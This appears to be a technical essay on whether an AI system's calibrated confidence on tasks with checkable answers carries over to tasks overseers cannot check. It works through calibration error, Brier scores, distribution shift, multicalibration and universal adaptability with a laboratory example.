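# Whether calibration on checkable tasks carries over to tasks overseers cannot check

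## Checkable tasks, uncheckable tasks and calibrated confidence

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. The idea comes from the forecasting literature, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that give a probability with each answer. Measuring calibration requires known answers, but people also give AI systems tasks whose answers nobody can check. It is an open question whether good calibration on checkable tasks is a reason to trust a system's confidence on uncheckable ones.

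Suppose a materials laboratory uses an AI research assistant that attaches a probability to everything it reports. It gives an 80% chance to each of four claims: a new compound melts below 300 degrees, a collaborator's 40-page proof is sound, a coating will survive ten years outdoors, and a battery project is the best of the three the laboratory is considering. The head of the laboratory can check the first claim by heating the compound. She has no such simple way to check the other three, but she still has to decide how much to rely on each figure.

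The *overseer* is the person, team or trusted weaker model that must decide whether to rely on an AI system's output. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that many approaches to training safe AI use weaker AI systems to supervise more capable ones. The *ground truth* is the correct answer or outcome against which a prediction is scored. A task is *checkable* if the overseer can obtain the ground truth when it is needed, with acceptable effort and expense, and *uncheckable* if the overseer cannot obtain it when it is needed. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that the overseer cannot judge directly. AISI's *Learning Theory*, from the same agenda, frames the problem as how to correctly reward the behaviour people want even when they cannot efficiently judge it.

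An overseer who only approves or rejects each answer learns little about her own judgement, whereas if she gave a probability, its error could at least be measured. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, argues that if the record of human review holds only accept or reject decisions, nobody can later tell a careful approval from a rubber stamp.

### Scoring ten forecasts

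Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use rain forecasts to explain calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains on 60% of those days. More formally, p(x) is the forecast for case x, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every forecast value v they use, the average of y over all cases with p(x) = v is v.

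Say the laboratory checks ten of the assistant's answers, five given at 90% and five at 50%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 too high |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.10 too low |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. Some variants square the gap or raise it to another power, but *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) prefers the plain version because it is the easiest to interpret.

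The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened, so a lower score is better. The four correct answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The five answers at 50% contribute 0.25 each, whether right or wrong. The total is 2.10, which divided by ten answers gives a score of 0.21.

Roth proves in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook on uncertainty estimation, that replacing each stated confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were correct lowers the Brier score by exactly the average squared calibration gap. In the example, the forecaster would say 80% instead of 90% and 60% instead of 50%. The average squared gap is 0.01, and the score falls from 0.21 to 0.20. The remaining score depends on how well the forecaster separates right answers from wrong ones and on how unpredictable the questions are.

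This is why the ECE is not enough on its own. An assistant that gave 70% confidence for all ten answers would have an ECE of zero, since seven of the ten were correct, but its confidence would be useless for telling good answers from bad. Its Brier score would be 0.21, the same as the original assistant's. Gopalan and Hu make the general point that a forecaster who always predicts the overall average is perfectly calibrated.

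Ten forecasts are also far too few to measure calibration. A perfectly calibrated assistant that gives five independent answers at 90% will get at least one wrong about 41% of the time, so the first row of the table is not evidence of overconfidence.

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in forecasts can cause a large change in the ECE. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two questions, one whose answer is always no and one whose answer is always yes. A forecaster who says 50% to both has an ECE of zero. Changing the forecasts to 49.9% for the first and 50.1% for the second makes them slightly better but raises the ECE to 0.499, because each forecast is now compared only with the outcome of its own question. Practitioners usually round forecasts into buckets to avoid this, but in the same example the bucketed score is either zero or nearly one half, depending on whether the number of buckets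 is odd or even. Two published ECE figures are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers bucketed their forecasts in the same way. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) found no consensus on how to measure the distance from perfect calibration, and proposed smoother alternatives.

### Why an answer may be out of reach

AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* lists expertise, cost and time as limits on human evaluation. All three apply to the laboratory's questions, which also pose a different kind of difficulty.

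The most common obstacle to checking an answer is that it takes too much time or money. The laboratory could repeat a six-month experiment to test one answer, but not every answer. Software is easier to check because programmers write tests that pass or fail. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) used such tests to study how well AI agents predict their own success at coding. It notes that studying other kinds of task would require either expensive human annotation or proxy measures that may not capture true success.

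The 40-page proof exceeds the overseer's skill, but another person, or several people together, may have the skill to check it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks too broad for any single expert. It uses complementary labels, where a specialist rules out a wrong answer without having to know the right one, to derive an unbiased estimate of an AI system's accuracy. The system's average performance can therefore be measured even on tasks that no expert can check alone.

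It will take ten years to find out how the coating holds up, which is too late for someone who must order the paint this month.

The choice among three projects has no agreed standard of truth. AISI gives research advice as an example of a task without a uniquely verifiable solution, and *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* puts scientific workflows such as hypothesis generation in a similar position, with writing and design more subjective still. For such tasks, it is unclear what a probability of being correct means. "80%" means the same for the proof and the coating as it did for the melting point, because there is a fact even though the overseer doesn't know it, but there may be no such fact for the battery project. The overseer could instead ask for the probability of an event, such as "four out of five specialists would rank this project first", and score that forecast.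 But the ground truth would then be the specialists' vote, so a perfectly calibrated assistant would be one that predicts specialists well, and how useful that is depends on the specialists.

### The boundary moves

All of these limits can change, except perhaps the last, and mathematics shows how quickly. A proof could once be checked only as far as expert readers had the patience to check it. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. Mathematicians can now produce formal proofs in Lean, a programming language for proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, usually by computer.

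In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them, so some manuscripts that only a specialist could judge in October will later become checkable by machine.

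A single manuscript can also contain both checked and unchecked results. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems have Lean code, but in about 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. Lean makes a proof easy to check, but someone still has to read the formal statement to confirm that it says what the paper says. One example from Xena is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. Just stating the classification of finite simple groups requires about 5,600 lines of definitions.

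Checking can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines of code, and Xena's author could not compile it until the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### From tasks with answers to tasks without

The mathematics for reasoning across this boundary comes from the study of distribution shift, where the cases a model is tested on differ from the cases it is used for. The *source* is the distribution of tasks with known answers, and the *target* is the distribution of tasks on which the overseer will use the predictions. For the laboratory, the source might be last year's questions that staff verified at the bench, and the target next year's questions that they will not verify.

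*Covariate shift* means that source and target contain different mixes of inputs, while the chance of a correct answer for any given input stays the same. Suppose the assistant is right on 90% of routine questions and 60% of hard ones. If hard questions rise from 20% of the total last year to 60% next year, accuracy falls from 84% to 72%, even though the assistant has not changed.

The *density ratio* (Roth calls it the likelihood ratio) is how many times more common an input is in the target than in the source. It is 3 for the hard questions, which rise from 20% to 60%, and one half for the routine ones, which fall from 80% to 40%. With these ratios, the overseer can work out next year's accuracy from last year's answers and the new questions, without any new answers. She counts each verified hard question three times and each routine one half a time, which gives an accuracy of 0.2 × 3 ×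 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.72.

*Overlap* is the condition that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. It fails if next year's questions include ten-year weathering and last year's had none. The density ratio for the weathering questions would then have a denominator of zero, and there would be no verified questions of that kind to weight more heavily.

*Concept shift* means that the chance of a correct answer for the same described input differs between source and target. The OpenAI manuscripts suggest how this can happen. Two of them could match in field, length and stated confidence, but one has a complete Lean proof of its main theorem and the other has none. The first theorem is correct, since otherwise the code would not have compiled. The second has no such assurance, and the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error all lacked Lean code. An estimate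 of the whole collection's reliability based on its fully formalised part would be near 100%, but that figure would mostly reflect Lean's checking.

Roth assumes covariate shift without concept shift. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, as he writes, it is "impossible in general" to give guarantees on new data from an arbitrary process without ever seeing its labels.

Uncheckable tasks are an identifiable group, since an overseer can sort her questions into those she could verify and those she could not, and might be able to write down a rule for doing so. A predictor can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within such a group. Gopalan and Hu describe a medical predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure much. The usual remedy, multicalibration, is to require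 calibration within each such group as well. A hospital can do this because it has records of how those patients fared. The overseer can define her group just as precisely, but she has no outcomes to compare with the forecasts, because the group consists of the tasks she cannot check.

### What the overseer wants from the number

How much this matters depends on what she means to do with the assistant's probabilities.

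She may want only *a correct average over many tasks*. If the assistant's confidence averages 70% over 200 answers, about 140 should be right, and she can plan to redo 60. Roth calls this marginal mean consistency and treats it as a minimal sanity check. The ten forecasts above pass it, with a mean confidence of 70% and seven correct, even though both confidence levels were off. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern in real language models. Their mean confidence on 958 items was 0.87 and their accuracy was 0.83, a gap of only 0.04, but their ECE was 0.139, more than three times as large. The models must therefore have been too confident at some levels and not confident enough at others, so that the errors partly cancelled.

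*Reliable confidence levels* matter once she acts on individual figures. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad for her as checking a right one, her best rule is to accept answers at 90% or above and check the rest. Gopalan and Hu prove that when forecasts are calibrated, treating them as the true probabilities does at least as well as any other rule based on the forecasts alone. If the rates in the table held over many more answers, one in five of the answers she accepted would be wrong, twice the rate she planned for, even though the average over all answers still looked fine.

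*Trust in one particular answer* requires more than calibration, even on checkable tasks. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster may give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and another 30% without contradiction, because each figure is an average over a different set of days. Roth gives the example of a life insurance customer called Bob, who will either die within the year or survive it. Bob's year cannot be repeated, so no data can reveal his individual probability. Roth does show that if two models disagree substantially on many cases, the outcomes will prove at least one of them wrong and supply a correction that improves it. But that procedure requires outcomes, so two assistants that disagree about the laboratory's unverified questions could go on disagreeing indefinitely.

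AISI worries about individual answers because in some settings one error could cause large-scale harm. Proofs about oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, typically guarantee good behaviour in all but a small fraction of cases, so such an error remains possible. If the laboratory's coating is for a bridge, the head of the laboratory still has to decide whether to accept a 1% chance that the answer is wrong, even if the 99% confidence is well calibrated.

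## What multicalibration guarantees where answers are known

Multicalibration came out of research on discrimination by algorithms. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that predicts who will repay a mortgage. Most people in one community are too poor to repay, so the lender gives everyone there the same low probability. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community but far too low for the members who could repay. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group that a simple enough rule can pick out from the data, including overlapping groups and groups that no law protects. The same mathematics applies to an AI system's confidence, with answers in place of borrowers and "correct" in place of "repaid".

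### Two definitions

Let X be everything on record about a question and the assistant's answer, such as topic, wording and length. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, p(X) the stated confidence, and E[…] the average over the source. The *test class* is a set of functions c that each give every input a weight between −1 and 1. The simplest kind picks out a group by giving its members weight 1 and everything else weight 0.

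*Multiaccuracy* with tolerance α requires, for every c in the test class,

|E[c(X)(Y − p(X))]| ≤ α.

For a group, this means that the average confidence is close to the share of correct answers. *Multicalibration* requires the same on each set where p(X) = v. Written out, for every c and every confidence level v,

|E[c(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (Y − v)]| ≤ α,

where 1{p(X) = v} is 1 for answers given at confidence v and 0 for all others.

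Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of its short answers, but states 100% confidence in a random half of them and 80% in the rest. Its average confidence is 90%, which matches its accuracy, so it is multiaccurate on short answers. It is not multicalibrated, because 10% of the answers it gives with 100% confidence are wrong.

Researchers use several versions of these inequalities. In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) average only over the answers at level v and exempt rare levels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the error relative to the size of the group, which protects small groups more but is harder to achieve. The test class can also contain general weights, including density ratios, which lets the guarantee carry over to other distributions.

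### Short answers and long answers

Suppose the laboratory has checked 1,000 answers that the assistant gave with 0.8 confidence, and 800 were correct. The assistant looks perfectly calibrated overall, but sorting the answers by length shows that it is overconfident at some lengths and underconfident at others.

| Group | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Old confidence | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
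| Short | 500 | 450 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Long | 500 | 350 | 70% | 0.8 | 0.7 |

For the function that picks out short answers, the average in the definition is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.05, so the assistant fails multiaccuracy at any tolerance below 0.05. The obvious fix is to raise its confidence to 0.9 on short answers and lower it to 0.7 on long ones.

Before the repair, the 800 correct answers contribute 0.04 each to the Brier score and the 200 wrong ones contribute 0.64 each. The total is 160, or 0.16 per answer. After the repair, the short answers contribute 450 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81 = 45, and the long ones contribute 350 × 0.09 + 150 × 0.49 = 105. The total falls to 150, or 0.15 per answer.

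The drop agrees with Roth's result on recalibration. Each of the two corrections closes a gap of 0.1 on half the answers, so each contributes 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 to the drop.

Better calibration within groups therefore went together with better accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, in general, making any predictor multicalibrated need not raise its average squared error by more than 6α, and that the error falls if the conversion changes the predictions a lot. Fairness criteria that equalise error rates between groups can lack this guarantee on accuracy, because even the true probabilities may not satisfy them.

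### Simulated marks and real marks

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe the same guarantee in terms of tests. Imagine two piles of files, each file holding a question, an answer and a mark of correct or incorrect. In one pile the marks are real. In the other, a computer drew them at random from the stated confidence, so that an answer at 0.8 had an 80% chance of the mark "correct". The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* if no test in a given class can tell the piles apart. Formally, for every test A in the class,

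|Pr[A accepts (X, real mark)] − Pr[A accepts (X, simulated mark)]| ≤ ε.

One test accepts a file if the answer is short and the mark is "correct". It accepts 45% of the real files, since 450 of the 1,000 answers are short and correct. At the old confidence of 0.8, it accepts 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the simulated files. The difference, 0.05, equals the violation of multiaccuracy. This is because the test accepts a real file with probability E[c(X)Y] and a simulated one with probability E[c(X)p(X)], and subtracting one from the other gives the expression in the definition. Once the confidence for short answers is raised to 0.9, the test accepts 45% of both the real and the simulated files.

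Conversely, every test defines two groups of inputs: those it accepts when the mark is "correct" and those it accepts when the mark is "incorrect". If the average confidence is right on both groups, the test cannot succeed.

Outcome indistinguishability is therefore equivalent to multiaccuracy when the tests use only the files, and to multicalibration when they also use the stated confidence, because a test can then accept only files with confidence v. The classes of tests and groups are closely related but not identical, and the tolerances change somewhat between the two definitions, but simple tests correspond to simple groups.

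Dwork and colleagues also consider tests that can query the predictor on chosen inputs, and tests that can read its code. These are much harder to pass. To pass tests of size s that use only the stated confidences, a predictor needs a size of roughly s/ε². If each test can make q queries, the bound grows to s·q^O(1/ε²). Under a plausible assumption about how hard it is to count cliques in a graph, a predictor that passes such tests must sometimes be far more complex than the tests. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should be able to query a system, because a record of its past predictions supports only weaker tests.

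### Correcting one group at a time

The learning algorithm repeats what the laboratory did with its short and long answers:

1. Start with the assistant's own confidences, or with 0.5 for everything.
2. Search the test class and the confidence levels for a set of answers whose share correct is too far from the stated confidence.
3. On that set, and nowhere else, replace the confidence with the share that were correct.
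4. Search again using the new confidences, and stop when no such set remains.

When groups overlap, correcting the confidence for one group can make it wrong for another. Suppose 200 of the 500 short answers concern alloys, and 160 of those are correct. Their confidence is now 0.9, so the algorithm lowers it to 0.8. The average confidence on short answers then drops to 0.86, although 90% of them are correct. The algorithm therefore next selects the 300 short answers still at 0.9, of which 290 are correct, and raises their confidence to about 0.97.

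The algorithm eventually stops because every correction lowers the squared error, even one that creates a fault in another group. In the example, the Brier score falls from 0.150 to 0.148 and then to about 0.147.

The general proof is short. Suppose a function c violates multiaccuracy, so that Δ = E[c(X)(Y − p(X))] is larger than α in absolute value. Change the prediction from p to p + Δc. The new squared error is

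E[(Y − p − Δc)²] = E[(Y − p)²] − 2Δ² + Δ²E[c²].

Since c lies between −1 and 1, E[c²] is at most 1, so the error falls by at least Δ², which is more than α². If a new prediction falls below 0 or above 1, moving it to the nearest of those bounds brings it closer to the outcome. The same argument works for multicalibration with c multiplied by 1{p(X) = v}. When c picks out a group, closing the whole gap at once, as in step 3, lowers the error at least as much.

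The Brier score starts no higher than 1 and cannot go below 0, so there can be at most 1/α² corrections. With a tolerance of α = 0.05, the limit is 400. If every prediction starts at 0.5, the Brier score starts at 0.25 and the limit is 100. The limit does not depend on the number of groups.

Corrections can keep creating new confidence levels, each covering fewer answers, which slows progress, so Roth's version rounds every corrected value to a grid. If the tolerance α applies to the average squared gap, this version stops after fewer than 4/α² rounds.

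The bound on the number of corrections is weaker when error is measured relative to group size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require accuracy to within α inside every group that makes up at least a share γ of the population. The algorithm may have to correct sets as small as about α²γ of the population, and correcting an error of α in a set that small lowers the squared error by only about α⁴γ. The number of corrections can therefore be of order 1/(α⁴γ). If α and γ are both 0.1, that is 100,000 before constant factors, compared with 100 under the definition that averages over all answers.

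### Finding the group to correct

Step 2 takes the most computation. The basic algorithm goes through the groups one by one, so its running time grows in proportion to their number. If the laboratory records 40 yes-or-no facts about each answer, there are about 1.5 million groups defined by the values of exactly four facts. If a group can be defined by any number of facts, there are about 12 quintillion.

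The alternative is to turn the search into a prediction problem. Each answer has a residual, Y − p(X), which at confidence 0.8 is +0.2 if the answer is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. If the assistant is overconfident on some group at one confidence level, membership of that group helps predict the residuals at that level. A learning algorithm can look for this pattern without listing every group.

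This requires a learning algorithm called a *weak agnostic learner*. Whenever some function in the test class has a correlation of at least ρ with the labels, the learner returns a function whose correlation with them is at least τ, where τ may be much smaller than ρ. It is weak because a small correlation is enough, and agnostic because it doesn't assume that any function in the class fits the labels well. The returned function need not belong to the test class. Moving the confidences a small step in its direction still lowers the squared error, so the stopping argument applies as before.

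Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that any method for learning multicalibrated predictors can be turned into a weak agnostic learner for the same class with modest extra computation. No method can therefore avoid the search, and agnostic learning is notoriously hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time for some test classes must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of groups. If the learner sometimes misses patterns, the algorithm may stop while the assistant is still badly overconfident on a group in the class.

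### How many checked answers it takes

Labels are easier to economise on than computing time. For one fixed function c, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the chance that an average over n checked answers is off by more than α to 2exp(−nα²/2). With |C| functions, the chance that at least one of the averages is off is at most |C| times as large. To keep it below δ, the laboratory needs

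n ≥ (2/α²) ln(2|C|/δ).

With α and δ both at 0.05, a thousand groups require about 8,500 checked answers and a million groups about 14,000. The requirement grows slowly because the same answers can be used to test all the groups.

This calculation assumes that the laboratory fixes the groups before it looks at the data. Multicalibration breaks this assumption, because the sets where p(X) = v depend on earlier corrections, which depended on the same answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use techniques from differential privacy to limit how much any single answer can influence the corrections. Roth instead counts the predictors that the algorithm could produce. Each round involves a choice of group, old value and new value, and there are fewer than 4/α² rounds, so the logarithm of the count is roughly (4/α²) ln(|G|/α²), where |G| is the number of groups. With either method, the number of checked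 answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reducing multicalibration error, summed over confidence levels, to ε takes about 1/ε³ checked answers, and that no method can do substantially better when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration takes only about 1/ε², because a predictor that always gives the overall average is enough. At ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, multicalibration takes 8,000 checked answers and ordinary calibration takes 400. By the same approximation, the original multicalibration algorithm, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, needed about 1/ε⁷, or 1.28 billion.

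The best rates came from methods that go through every group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies the case where the groups are too numerous to list and the learner can reach them only through a subroutine that returns the best-fitting function in the class. The size of the class is then measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can divide into two parts in every possible way. Okoroafor's algorithm needs about d/ε³ checked answers, whereas listing the groups needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². At ε = 0.05 and d = 100, that is about 800,000 answers compared with 48,000. Okoroafor also proves that learners limited to a reasonable number of calls to the subroutine cannot avoid needing the extra answers, at least when d is above roughly 1/ε.

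### One set of confidences for many decisions

Suppose checking an answer takes the laboratory one unit of effort, and accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as losing L units. The best rule is to accept an answer when (1 − p)L is less than 1 and to check it otherwise. The value of L depends on the project, since a wrong melting point in a draft memo does less harm than one in a furnace setting. The table gives the combined total of effort and harm, in these units, for the 1,000 answers.

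| Cost of accepting a wrong answer | Accept above | Total cost at 0.8 for all | Total cost at 0.9 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 800 | 700 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The corrected confidences are never worse and sometimes clearly better, and correcting them did not require knowing L. *Omniprediction* is the general form of this property. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that, for every loss function in a large family, leads to decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in the test class for that loss. The user only has to choose the best response to the stated probability. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that multicalibration gives this guarantee for all loss functions that are convex and do not change too steeply.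 If every rule in the class is poor, decisions nearly as good as the best rule's may be poor too.

Some of these uses don't require full multicalibration, but multiaccuracy alone can be too weak. Casacuberta and colleagues construct a multiaccurate predictor from which no further processing can extract any information about the labels, even though some rule in the test class has a correlation of one half with them (a yes-or-no rule with that correlation is right three times out of four). If a multiaccurate predictor is also calibrated over the whole population, rounding its predictions to yes or no does at least as well as the best rule in the class. This combination, called *calibrated multiaccuracy*, is about as hard to learn as multiaccuracy alone. It may be enough for an overseer who wants only good yes-or-no decisions on tasks like those she has checked.

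Ordinary training already provides part of the guarantee. A model that minimises squared error over all weighted sums of the functions in the test class must be multiaccurate, because otherwise adding a small multiple of some function c in the class would lower the error. The model may still be miscalibrated, because correcting only the answers at one confidence level usually requires a function that is not such a weighted sum.

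Large neural networks avoid this limitation because they can represent the correction. Suppose a network has the lowest squared error possible for its size, but a much smaller network computes a c that exposes a violation larger than α. Joining the two and adding a few units to apply the correction would give a slightly larger network with an error lower by at least α². The error can fall by that much at most 1/α² times, so such violations can occur at only a limited number of sizes. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues made this argument precise in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), proving that for all but a bounded number of network sizes, minimising squared error gives multicalibration with respect to all groups that a smaller network can identify. The theorem concerns the true minimum, which training may not reach, so experiments are needed to determine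 whether real models are multicalibrated.

### Limits that remain when every answer is known

A group that makes up less than α of all answers cannot violate the definitions above, however wrong the assistant is about it. If 15 of the 1,000 questions concern radioactive samples, the assistant could be certain of all 15 answers, get every one wrong, and still pass at a tolerance of 0.02. Measuring error relative to group size prevents this, but small groups then need more data. In the bound of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, halving the size of the smallest protected group multiplies the number of checked answers needed by about 2.8.

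Multicalibration guarantees nothing about groups outside the test class. Suppose all 150 wrong long answers relied on the same faulty handbook, and the laboratory's records do not show which handbook the assistant used. No function of X can then pick out those answers. A confidence of 0.7 passes every test, even though the long answers that used the handbook are all wrong and the rest are all right. A richer test class helps only if the records contain the relevant fact.

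The overseer also cannot demand calibration on every possible group. One such group is the answers that turned out to be wrong, and even an honest forecaster is miscalibrated on it if they gave those answers a positive probability of being right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only on groups that someone could have identified from the data before the outcomes were known.

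Measuring violations is difficult as well. Suppose an assistant is perfectly calibrated at 0.8 on each of 1,000 separate groups, and the laboratory checks 50 answers from each. The chance is above 90% that at least one group will have 31 or fewer correct answers, which looks like overconfidence of at least 18 percentage points. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) divides each group's error by the error expected from chance alone, then reports the largest result. In the paper's tests on two standard datasets, the measure became noisy without this division.

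Even with unlimited data, finding the worst group can take too much computing. The usual multicalibration error takes one function c, adds up its absolute errors over all confidence levels, and reports the largest total for any c. To find that total, an auditor has to choose at each level whether to look for overconfidence or underconfidence, and each combination of choices needs its own search. Twenty levels allow more than a million combinations. Okoroafor proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that for some test classes no efficient algorithm can even approximate the largest total, although a single search is fast. For those classes, training a multicalibrated predictor is easier than measuring how far someone else's predictor falls short. An overseer who buys her assistant from a company faces the harder task, but she can instead measure the swap multicalibration error,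 a stricter quantity that allows a different c at each level and needs only 40 searches for 20 levels. If the swap error is low, the ordinary error is also low.

Passing every test in a class that an efficient algorithm can work through does not guarantee that the confidence in a single answer is close to the truth. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a population in which half the cases are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, but no efficient test can tell the halves apart. A predictor that assigns 0.5 to every case passes all such tests and is off by 0.5 each time. The laboratory's long answers present the same problem if nobody recorded the handbook. The overseer can expect about 70 of the next 100 answers to be correct, provided they come from the same source, but she can't use the 0.7 beside each one to tell which 30 to throw out.

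## Theorems that carry the guarantee to unlabelled tasks

After the corrections, the laboratory's predictor gives 0.9 to short answers and 0.7 to long ones, and its guarantee covers further answers from the same source. The answers that nobody can check will probably have a different mix of lengths. Half of the 1,000 checked answers were long. Suppose that 90% of the uncheckable ones are long, perhaps because hard questions take more words to answer.

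The assistant's original confidence of 0.8 was calibrated over the checked answers, so someone relying on it would expect 80% of the uncheckable answers to be correct. The corrected predictor gives an average of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72. If long answers are still right 70% of the time and short ones 90%, then 72% of the uncheckable answers are correct, and the head of the laboratory has found this figure without checking any of them. Several theorems generalize this arithmetic, and together they are the strongest mathematical case for carrying calibration over to uncheckable tasks.

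### Rewriting the target error as a source error

Let r(x) be the chance that an answer with description x is correct. Under covariate shift, r(x) is the same in the source and the target. Call the frequency of each description S(x) in the source and T(x) in the target. The average error on the target is

E_target[Y − p(X)] = Σ T(x) · (r(x) − p(x)).

Now multiply and divide each term by S(x). The fraction T(x)/S(x) is the density ratio w(x), so

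E_target[Y − p(X)] = Σ S(x) · w(x) · (r(x) − p(x)) = E_source[w(X)(Y − p(X))].

The derivation needs both earlier conditions. If r(x) differed between source and target, the last step would fail. Without overlap, S(x) would be zero for some x, making the division impossible.

The final expression contains no target labels, and it is the same expression that multiaccuracy bounds, with the density ratio w in place of the test function c. If w belongs to the test class and a predictor is multiaccurate on the source with tolerance α, its average prediction over the target is off by at most α. If the test class allows only weights between −1 and 1, the laboratory has to divide w by its largest value W before testing it, and the bound becomes Wα.

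In the example, the density ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for long answers and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for short ones. With the original confidence of 0.8, long answers contribute 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.05 to the average error on the source and short ones contribute +0.05. These cancel, so the assistant looked calibrated. Weighting the two contributions by the density ratios gives the average error on the target, 1.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.08, which is the gap between 80% confidence and 72% accuracy.

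The corrected predictor will still have some bias. If that bias is at most α = 0.01 in each of the two group tests, the error on the target is at most 1.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so between 70% and 74% of the uncheckable answers are correct. Each group makes up half of the source, so a bias of 0.01 in the test corresponds to two percentage points within the group. The laboratory doesn't yet have enough data to confirm a bias that small. With 500 checked long answers, it can estimate their success rate only to within about four points at 95% confidence, and two points would take about 2,000 long answers.

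The same two group tests cover every mix of long and short answers, because the density ratio for any mix is a weighted sum of the two groups. If 60% of next month's answers are long, the laboratory can expect 78% of that month's answers to be correct, without collecting new labels.

### Universal adaptability

In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) developed this idea for medical and social surveys. A research team may have outcomes from one hospital and want to estimate outcomes at many others, whose patients differ in age, income and health. Statisticians usually handle this by *propensity-score reweighting*. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a record with description x came from the source, if source and target supply equal numbers of records. For a long answer, e(x) is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%, so the ratio (1 − e)/e is 1.8, which is the density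 ratio again.

In practice, the analyst fits a model, usually a logistic regression, to distinguish source records from target records. The analyst then uses the fitted ratios to weight the labelled data, as the head of the laboratory did with last year's routine and hard questions. Weighting the long and short answers in the same way gives 72%, the same as the corrected predictor.

Reweighting requires a new propensity model for each target and access to the labelled source records. With a multiaccurate predictor, the analyst only has to average the predictions over the new, unlabelled records. Kim and colleagues suggest that a research organisation could publish one such predictor and let communities with few resources apply it to their own populations. Similarly, a company selling an AI assistant could give customers a predictor to apply to their own tasks without needing to see the company's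 labelled tests.

Kim and colleagues call a predictor *universally adaptable* if, for every target, its error in estimating the average outcome is at most β larger than the error of reweighting with the best propensity model in a chosen family. They prove that a predictor has this property, with β = α + Δ, if it passes the multiaccuracy test with tolerance α for the density ratio implied by every model in the family. Here Δ is the average gap, over the source, between the best model's density ratio and the true one.

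The proof splits the target error into three parts. Let w be the true density ratio and c the ratio from the propensity model. Then

E_source[w(Y − p)] = E_source[c(Y − p)] + E_source[(w − c)Y] − E_source[(w − c)p].

Multiaccuracy keeps the first term on the right within α. The middle term is the error that reweighting with c would make, and the last is at most Δ because p never exceeds 1. An overseer can get a tighter bound by combining the last two terms. Since Y − p lies between −1 and 1, their sum is at most Δ in absolute value, so the target error is at most α + Δ regardless of the reweighting error.

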